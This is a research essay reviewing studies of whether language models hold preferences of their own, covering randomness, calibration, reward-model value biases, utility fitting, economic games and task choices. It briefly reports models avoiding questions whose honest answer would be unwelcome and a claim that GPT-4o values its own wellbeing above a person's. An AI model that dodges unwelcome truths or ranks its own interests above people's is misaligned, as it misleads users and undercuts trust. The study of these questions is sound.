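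West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked Llama 3.1 models for a random integer from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 answers from each. The base models' answers were fairly even, but 7 was the most common. Psychologists have long known that people also choose 7 too often, so an accurate predictor of people would show the same bias. The 70-billion-parameter base model was further from uniform than the 8-billion-parameter one. Larger models usually predict text better, so we might expect this if the bias comes from the text. However, West and Potts compared the answers with a uniform distribution, not with the numbers that people actually write.

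Wagner and Abend mention research showing that models favour heads even when the prompt says that a coin is fair, and they attribute this to how often "heads" appears in the training text. If they are right, the bias towards heads reflects the training data, even though it doesn't match the odds of a fair coin.

None of this shows that a base model has a preference of its own. But the evidence is limited, because few researchers have compared a base model with its own corpus, context by context and subject by subject.

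### What changes after post-training

Post-training makes much larger differences. Nakkiran and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on instructions systematically breaks calibration, and the post-trained models in their experiments were not reliably calibrated in any style of answer.

Other results are more mixed. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested models on multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. When GPT-4 gave an answer a probability of about 0.96, it was right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) examined models that answer questions about images and found that fine-tuning improved calibration on more datasets than it worsened. So we can't assume that further training always makes a model's probabilities less accurate.

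The results on randomness are more consistent. West and Potts compared each base model with four post-trained versions of it. When they asked for a single number, all the post-trained versions were at least roughly ten times further from uniform than the base model. Llama's own instruction-tuned version answered 7 most of the time. When they asked for ten numbers in a row, the base models' sequences most often contained three repeats, as truly random sequences do, but the post-trained versions' sequences most often contained none. Avoiding repeats makes the overall frequencies more even, and at 70 billion parameters three of the four versions were closer to uniform than the base model by that measure, although their sequences were still less random.

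The models also played rock paper scissors against a program that could read their probabilities and chose the best reply to their most likely move. A perfectly random player would win as often as it lost. The larger base model lost 15 percentage points more often than it won, and the instruction-tuned version lost 50 points more often, so their predictability worked against any preference they may have had for winning. Post-trained models were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss.

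Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked models to draw from a distribution stated in the prompt. They measured the error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences in probability. A program that always wrote "rain" would have an error of 0.5 on the drought prompt. These are the average errors for three families over five target distributions:

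| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models also did poorly, and all of them failed on two of the five targets. But in OLMo-2, whose developers have released the model from each stage of training, the error grew at every stage of post-training. It rose from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after training on comparisons and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Training Qwen2.5 on a lot more code slightly lowered its error, to 0.17, so more training alone doesn't cause the problem.

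Jang and colleagues also scaled the change that instruction tuning had made to Qwen's parameters by different amounts. The error was 0.20 with none of the change, 0.46 with all of it, and 0.52 with 125% of it. This is good evidence that the tuning itself makes the model more predictable.

This departure is weaker evidence of a preference for any particular answer. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, it always wrote A. When they swapped the probabilities, it wrote B. So it has no fixed preference for A, and it gave the answer that greedy decoding would give if the model had the right probabilities. Asked for a number from 1 to 100, it wrote 42 in 78% of cases, and when told not to pick 42, it wrote 37 in 52%. Other instruction-tuned models settled on 73, 47, 53 and 1. Since GPT-4o's favourite number changes with the wording of the request,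 it doesn't look much like something the model cares about.

GPT-4o could also describe the distributions that it failed to draw from. When Jang and colleagues asked it to list the probabilities instead of giving one answer, its average error fell from 0.52 to 0.03. Its probabilities for a single answer didn't reflect information it had, which fits Wagner and Abend's view that instruction tuning teaches a model to give the best answer.

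### Raters' taste for familiar text

Some of the lost variety may come from the people who rate answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, collected 6,874 pairs of answers in which raters had judged both answers to the same prompt equally correct. They then checked whether the answer that a base model found more probable also got a higher rating for helpfulness. It tended to, and when they modelled the reward as

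reward = true usefulness + α × ln(base model's probability)

they estimated α at 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. They explain this by research in psychology showing that people like what is familiar and easy to read. Probable answers may also be clearer, however, and a rating for correctness wouldn't capture that.

If developers use this reward with a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy is proportional to

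p₀^(1 + α/β) × exp(true usefulness/β)

where p₀ is the base model's probability. Suppose "rain", "clouds" and "help" are equally useful. If α equals β, the result is the same as sampling from the base model at a temperature of 0.5. If α is 0.57 and β is 0.1, "rain" gets about 97%. A mild taste among raters can therefore remove nearly all the variety from a model's answers.

Relative to the pretraining data, this model passes the test. It gives more probability to typical text in every context, which makes its predictions less accurate. But the preference isn't for any particular subject, since it favours "rain" after the farmer's prompt and "sunshine" after the bride's. An engineer could get the same effect by lowering the temperature, and few people would say that this had given the model a new desire. Any actual preference for typical text here belongs to the raters.

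A fixed favourite would be better evidence. *Taking LLMs Seriously* mentions the name Elara, which language models give to an implausible number of fictional characters. If Elara turns up too often in romances, detective stories and science fiction alike, the models favour that name in particular. The essay's guess, for which it cites no measurements, is that base models choose names about as well as an average author and that later training causes the overuse. It suggests this could happen because reinforcement learning will favour whichever name scores highest, even if the scores hardly differ. If one name scores 0.1 more than another and β is 0.01, the best policy multiplies its odds relative to the other by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so a difference too small for any rater to notice could produce a huge excess of one name.

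Post-trained models can have too much variety as well as too little. Skobelev and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models on programming problems and compared the structure of their programs with human solutions. Two Gemma models wrote programs that were too similar to each other, while two Qwen models wrote programs that were too different. When the same models answered questions from three large opinion surveys, three of the four repeated their own answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people from the same demographic group agreed with each other.

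Further training on human answers with ordinary log loss corrected both kinds of error. After about 3,000 survey answers, all four models were typically within 10% of the human level. One model had started close to that level and got much worse when trained on small samples before it improved. If these models had a preference for predictable answers, a fairly modest amount of prediction training removed most of its effect.

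Zhang and colleagues compared a model's output with a corpus directly. When they asked models to name a US state, the models kept naming a few, such as California and Texas. When they instead asked Claude 4 Sonnet for several states with their probabilities, the probabilities, averaged over ten responses, were close to how often each state's name appears in RedPajama, a public collection of training text (the KL divergence was 0.12 nats). This is only a rough baseline, because RedPajama is a stand-in for whatever Anthropic used, and how often a state appears in text isn't how often people name it when asked for one.

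### Differences in values between base models

The Oxford study *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* provides the best evidence that base models differ on something like values. Developers usually make reward models from existing language models. The researchers had ten leading reward models, some based on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma, score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

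Llama-based models gave higher ranks to words about agency, such as "success", and Gemma-based models to words about communion, such as "friends". When the question was about the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed. The reversal matters because a model that gave "success" a higher probability regardless of the question would rank it higher for both questions. The difference was moderate, however, and only relative, since communion words outnumbered agency words on average even among the ten words that Llama-based models scored highest.

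The pretrained models' own probabilities showed the same reversal. To compare the instruction-tuned versions, the researchers multiplied each word's log ratio by its average probability under the two models, which removes most of the influence of very improbable words. In all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model, "Freedom" scored higher on the Llama side than "Love" did.

They then trained new reward models from Llama and Gemma using the same ratings and settings. In one experiment with 77,000 comparisons, the difference between the two shrank during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. With another set of ratings, the two became close after about 100,000 comparisons, but reward models based on Qwen still differed from both at that point.

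This shows that the choice of base model affects what a reward model favours even when the human ratings are the same, but not that either base model departs from its own training data. Suppose "freedom" follows such questions 30% of the time in Llama's corpus and 10% of the time in Gemma's. If both models match their data perfectly, each has a log ratio of zero relative to its own corpus, but the log ratio between them is 1.10. The values would then be those of the people whose writing each company collected.

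The reward models are harder to interpret because they disagreed despite learning from the same ratings. But raters mostly compare full answers to ordinary requests, and may never have judged whether freedom is greater than love. On such questions the ratings provide no clear baseline, so each model relies on what it learned earlier.

To find out whether the base models depart systematically from their training data, researchers would need to count how often people give each answer in that data. OLMo-2 would be a good place to start, because its developers have released the whole training pipeline. If its base model used communion words more often than its corpus does in answers to questions, in wedding speeches and in obituaries, that would be a systematic departure.

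## Whether preferences measured in language models are stable

Researchers usually measure a language model's preferences by having it choose between two options many times and checking whether its answers fit a ranking. A good fit is informative, but it could come from a preference of the model's own, the opinions of a character that the prompt evokes, or a habit such as choosing the option labeled A. To tell these apart, researchers have to change the question and see which answers stay the same.

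### Comparing 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They gave a model two of these at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". For each pair, they collected ten answers in each order. If a model picks the kayak nine times when it comes first and seven times when it comes second, its probability of choosing the kayak is 0.8.

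They then fitted Thurstone's random utility model, which gives each outcome an average utility and normally distributed noise with its own variance. If the kayak's average is one unit above a coffee mug's, and the noise in the difference between them has a standard deviation of 1, the kayak should be chosen 84% of the time. The researchers estimated the averages and variances from 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs of the 500 outcomes, and tested the fit on other pairs.

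GPT-4o's utilities correctly predicted its choice in 92.0% of the new pairs, compared with 50.3% for utilities fitted to random answers. The utilities do more than redescribe the choices they were fitted to, because each outcome had to keep the same utility whatever it was compared with. Circular preferences were also rarer in more capable models. Mazeika and colleagues say that fewer than 1% of triples are circular in the largest models, although the figure they give for GPT-4o works out at about 2.5%.

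Capability, measured by scores on the general-knowledge test MMLU, had a correlation of 0.76 with how well utilities fitted a model's choices. The experiments covered 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones. All were chat or instruction-tuned versions, so the correlation doesn't show whether utilities would also fit the choices of base models.

More capable models also came closer to satisfying expected utility theory. The researchers asked about lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared each lottery's fitted utility with the average utility of its prizes. The gap shrank as MMLU scores rose. The same happened when the prompt gave no probabilities, as with a future election whose possible winners each had a utility.

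Another test used 20 short stories about means and ends. In one, Bob either works hard for a promotion or doesn't, and hard work makes promotion more likely. The better the model, the more its utilities for hard work and idleness reflected the likely outcomes of each. This pattern was much weaker when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, so that hard work made promotion less likely. A chooser who only wanted Bob promoted should have adapted to the new probabilities. The models' utilities seem to have depended partly on what usually happens in such situations.

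Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems that go beyond repeating biases in their training data. They report some alarming values, calculating that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life and that it values its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. However, the second result comes from outcomes about "you", so it shows selfishness only if "you" refers to GPT-4o. The word could instead refer to a person, since in another outcome "you" receive a kayak.

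### Separating a model from its characters and habits

Suppose a researcher asks a model whether it would rather have rain or sunshine tomorrow. She tells it to answer as the farmer or as the bride, and lists rain either first or second. These are the log odds of choosing rain:

| Who answers | Rain listed first | Rain listed second |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Bride | −0.5 | −2.5 |

The four log odds average 0.5, which is a general lean towards rain. The farmer's average is 2 above this and the bride's is 2 below it. For both characters, a habit of favouring the first option adds 1 to the log odds when rain comes first and subtracts 1 when it comes second.

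If the model had only the habit of choosing the first option, it would choose rain whenever rain came first. If only the characters had preferences, the farmer would choose rain and the bride sunshine whatever the order or wording, but their answers would show no shared tendency. A preference of the model's own should shift every character's answers in the same direction, even when the researcher asks for an essay or an action instead of a letter.

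But the general lean depends on which characters she includes. With two farmers and one bride, it would be 1.17 instead of 0.5. To attribute the lean to the model, she would have to show that the model's farmers and brides both choose rain more often than real farmers and brides do. We needed the same comparison with a baseline to detect a departure from the training data.

### Order and wording

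When Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. With $10,000 it took the money in both orders, and with $1,000 it took the car in both. They argue that always answering "A" is how a model expresses indifference when it has to pick a letter. In support, they show that averaging over the two orders makes utilities fit much better for a wide range of models.

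A simple habit of favoring the label A would produce the same pattern. Suppose the label adds 2 to an option's log odds. If the money is better by only 0.5, the model answers "A" 92% of the time when A is the money and 82% of the time when A is the car. If the money is better by 4, the model picks the money nearly always when it is A and 88% of the time when it is B. Averaging over the two orders removes most of the habit's effect, so the improved fit doesn't show that the choice of letter means anything. But Mazeika and colleagues are right that order effects in close comparisons don't make the rest of the ranking meaningless.

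*Utility Engineering* also tested whether the utilities stayed similar when the questions were presented differently. The researchers translated the questions into six languages, added typing errors, rephrased the request, replaced the labels A and B with others, and placed the questions after long records of programming work. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the utilities from the different versions were strongly correlated.

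Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found much less stability. They gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, and changed only whether the answer scale ran up or down and whether the model replied with a number or in words. These changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human surveys, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

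In a second experiment, the models compared cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values. Requiring an explanation before the rating had a large effect on ratings of letters that differed in long-term or short-term outlook (effect size 0.77) and almost none on ratings of letters that differed in attitudes to hierarchy (0.015). Telling the model that it was a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach also changed some of the ratings. These changes to the prompt are more substantial than reversing a scale, because the explanation becomes part of the text that the model continues when it gives its rating, and a job applicant might reasonably judge a letter differently from a manager.

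The two sets of results may be compatible, because Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes differ so much. Suppose that utilities have a standard deviation of 1 across all the outcomes, and that each wording independently shifts every utility by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3. The utilities from two wordings then have a correlation of 1/(1 + 0.09), or about 0.92. For a narrower set of outcomes whose utilities have a standard deviation of only 0.1, the same shifts give a correlation of 0.01/(0.01 + 0.09), or 0.1. A model could therefore reliably rank a kayak above an asteroid strike while its answers to a question about politics depended mostly on the wording.

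### Allowing "no preference"

Khan and colleagues also retested Mazeika and colleagues' finding about lives in different countries. They asked GPT-4o to compare every pair of 11 countries in both directions, using either a four-point scale that forced it to favour one side or a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint. On the four-point scale, it favoured some countries over others, much as in the original study. On the five-point scale, it chose "No preference" every time. Khan and colleagues averaged the ratings and did not calculate exchange rates, so their test was not an exact replication.

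*Utility Engineering* contains a possible reply. It says that GPT-4o may deny favouring one country's people if asked outright, even though its choices as a whole imply that it does. On this view, the neutral answer is another such denial. Similarly, we may doubt a man who says that all lives are equal but favours the same nationality whenever he has to choose.

On the same paper's account of order effects, GPT-4o expresses indifference by always choosing the same letter. If it were indifferent between all the countries, averaging over both orders should give them the same score. The scores differed, so something favours some countries when the model has to choose. But the effect may be very slight, since a forced choice can turn a small difference in log odds into a complete ranking.

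The neutral answer could also be a learned response, because post-training may well teach assistants to say that all lives have equal value. A researcher could avoid asking for a comparison, for example by requesting a disaster relief budget for one country at a time, keeping every other detail the same, and checking whether the amounts follow the forced-choice ranking.

### One model with many characters

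Mazeika and colleagues also asked models to answer as particular politicians, by adding a sentence such as "You are Joe Biden." The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at 0.13. The same parameters can therefore produce very different rankings. When the prompt names nobody, the ranking may belong to the assistant that post-training taught the model to portray. If answers sometimes come from different characters, that could explain why fixed scores plus independent noise did so poorly in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*.

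*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, also tested ten open-weight models with a version of the dictator game. Player A offers player B a share of some money. If B accepts, they divide it that way, and if B refuses, A keeps everything. A selfish player A should therefore offer nothing. Most of the models tended to offer about half, but Google's Gemma 3 offered nothing.

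To estimate preferences from the offers, Cook and colleagues assumed that player A values an offer at

(1 − p) − α × max(1 − 2p, 0) − β × max(2p − 1, 0)

plus Gumbel noise. Here α measures dislike of getting more than the other player and β measures dislike of getting less. Below an even split, raising p by 0.01 costs A 0.01 in money and reduces the α term by 0.02α. An even split is therefore best when α is above 0.5 (and β isn't negative). Converted from logarithms, the estimates of α are about 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick, 1.5 for Phi 4 and 3.7 for OLMo 2. Cook and colleagues compare them with averages from human experiments of roughly 0.4 for α and 0.5 for β. The size of the pot made almost no difference to the models' offers, which they take as evidence that the preferences are consistent.

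Some models' offers depended heavily on the role the prompt gave them. Mistral Small 3.1 recommended offering about 1% when it advised player A. As player A, it offered about 16% when the prompt described the game in the first person and 44% when it used the third person. Llama 4 Scout went from about 1% as an adviser to about 45% as a player. An adviser is supposed to look after the client's money, so both answers may be reasonable portrayals of different people, in which case α describes the person portrayed and not the model.

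The models' explanations suggest another source for the offers. Gemma 3's explanation described its offer as a bet that the other player would accept something rather than nothing, and Phi 4's stated that people commonly accept offers of 40% to 50%. These are good reasons in the better-known ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing, but not in this game, where A keeps everything if B refuses. The models may have been repeating what people write about bargaining experiments. Cook and colleagues saw signs of knowledge about such experiments in the models' reasoning and did not try to separate it from preference.

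They then disguised the game as a currency trade with the same payoffs, and offers generally moved towards zero. This is evidence against a general dislike of unequal payoffs, but it doesn't show that the models were inconsistent. Someone who shares money with a stranger in an experiment might see no reason to give a bank a discount.

Giving the models personas had less effect. Cook and colleagues tried 60 fictional Americans with different jobs, ages and home towns. The choice of persona explained about two thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but no more than 6% for any of the other models. When Mistral Small was given the persona of an accountant, it offered 45%, and its answer described this as fitting her professional values. A pattern that persists across 60 personas looks more like a property of the model than of any one persona. It could still come from accurate prediction,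 if these people would mostly make similar offers, or from a tendency to write numbers close to one half.

Cook and colleagues also changed the models' internal states. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed in only a few words, such as "a rationally optimizing agent" and "a fair and equitable agent", and recorded the difference in internal activity. Adding a multiple of this difference to the model's activity during the game moved its offers towards zero or one half, depending on the sign. A large enough multiple made even Gemma 3's offers more equal. This shows that something inside the models represents fairness and affects what they offer. But the researchers found it by describing fair and selfish agents, so it may be what the models use to portray such agents.

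Patience was harder to measure. In a job-search game, the model had to accept a daily wage permanently or wait for a better offer. Larger models mostly accepted wages above some threshold, and Cook and colleagues used the threshold to estimate how much the model valued the next day's income relative to today's. The average estimates were between about 0.2 and 0.8. Describing the game as a job search instead of the sale of a financial asset raised the estimate from about 0.18 to 0.64 for Mistral Small 3.1 and lowered it from about 0.58 to 0.20 for Phi 4. If each model had a fixed level of patience, the description of the game should not have changed the estimate this much.

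### Whether the answers are only text about preferences

One objection to all these studies is that they measure what models write about preferences. Cook and colleagues largely accept this. They say that language models don't want anything, since they aren't sentient, but that economists can usefully describe regularities in the models' behaviour as preferences.

Mazeika and colleagues use "utility" in the technical sense, and point out that a model's answers could have failed to fit any utility function. They suggest that models' utilities become more alike with scale because the models' training data overlap. But they argue that these utilities are more than simple biases, because they have much more structure and can guide behaviour.

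However, text about preferences also has structure. Most people prefer $500,000 to $10, and prefer either to being in an asteroid strike. A model that accurately predicted a sensible person's answers would therefore have a mostly transitive ranking, and would probably value a lottery somewhere between its prizes. Larger models would predict these answers better, and accurate models would come to resemble one another. These findings show that the answers are coherent, but not whose preferences the answers express.

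Two further results are meant to show that the utilities reflect more than how a model chooses between the letters A and B. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the most capable models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers also trained linear functions to predict utilities from a network's internal activity. For large models, utilities estimated this way predicted the models' choices almost as well as utilities fitted directly to those choices.

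The painting result is evidence against a mere habit of picking certain letters, since the model had to name the painting. But the choice was hypothetical, and a fictional character would also save the same painting in either format. The internal result suggests that large models compute something like the value of an outcome before they choose. This value could still be an estimate of how much people value the outcome, which a model would need anyway to predict text well.

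### Choosing a task and then doing it

A model's choice would be better evidence of its preferences if it affected what the model did next. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, asked 20 models to choose between two tasks and then work on the one they chose. The researchers fitted each option's score together with a term for its position, which removed the effect of the models' often large tendency to favour position A or B.

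In one experiment, each model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and others creative, such as writing metaphors. At the same length of output, models usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious. This difference was larger in more capable models. A dislike of long answers wouldn't explain the difference, because it would affect both kinds of task.

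In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from Quora, but a program had written some to elicit the kind of text that models write when they can write anything. Nearly every model chose these "leisure" questions most often. Style could explain part of this, since people wrote the other questions and the models also favoured well-written ones. Models also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. By the paper's estimate, this feature would lower a question's chance of being chosen from 50% to about 14%.

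The models' preferences among types of question were fairly similar, with a typical rank correlation of 0.79. Their preferences among kinds of professional work were less similar, with correlations of around 0.5 to 0.6 and very little similarity between some pairs of models. Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives don't easily explain many of these preferences. For example, developers often reward models for doing tedious work, which wouldn't easily explain a preference against it. But people also write a great deal about how boring such work is, so a model could have learned this preference from text.

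Wang and colleagues call their method incentive-compatible, a term economists use when people do best by revealing their true preferences. A person who chooses to sort 160 words gives up the time it takes. It is less clear what a model loses by choosing the longer task, and it writes its choice before starting the work. One could offer the same choices with and without requiring the work. If the probabilities were identical, the requirement would have added nothing to a hypothetical question.

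Other studies that Wang and colleagues discuss suggest that models often don't act on the values they state. In 2025, Shen, Clark and Mitra found a substantial gap between models' stated values and their actions. Huang and colleagues (2026) found that different models stated nearly identical values but often behaved differently from their own descriptions. A preference of the model's own should appear both when a prompt asks about values and when it calls for action. The two kinds of prompt may instead evoke different characters, or post-training may have taught the model a standard answer to questions about values.

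### Before and after post-training

Comparing a model at different stages of training could show where a measured preference comes from. In *Inside you are many wolves*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied how models balance honesty against kindness. Each prompt described someone who had done something, such as baking a cake, and gave a second person's real opinion of it as a number of stars. The model chose what the second person would say, from "terrible" to "amazing". The researchers then estimated how much weight the choices gave to being informative, being kind and appearing to balance the two in a certain way.

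Researchers trained Llama and Qwen models on two collections of rated responses with two training methods, and repeated the test at regular intervals. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. By the end, the choice between Llama and Qwen still seemed to matter more than the choice of ratings or method, so much of the original difference between the models remained. However, all the runs started from instruction-tuned versions, which already had some post-training, so the experiment can't separate the effects of a base model's training on text from those of its developers' later training.

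A researcher could make that comparison by giving a base model and its post-trained version the same transcripts, in which a farmer, a bride and several other people each choose between pairs of outcomes. Suppose the speakers differ as real people do under the base model, but the post-trained version shifts them all towards the same outcomes, whichever order the outcomes are listed in and whether or not a neutral option is offered. The shift would then come from post-training and would not belong to any one speaker. If the shift appeared only for an AI assistant, it would be better to attribute the preference to that character.
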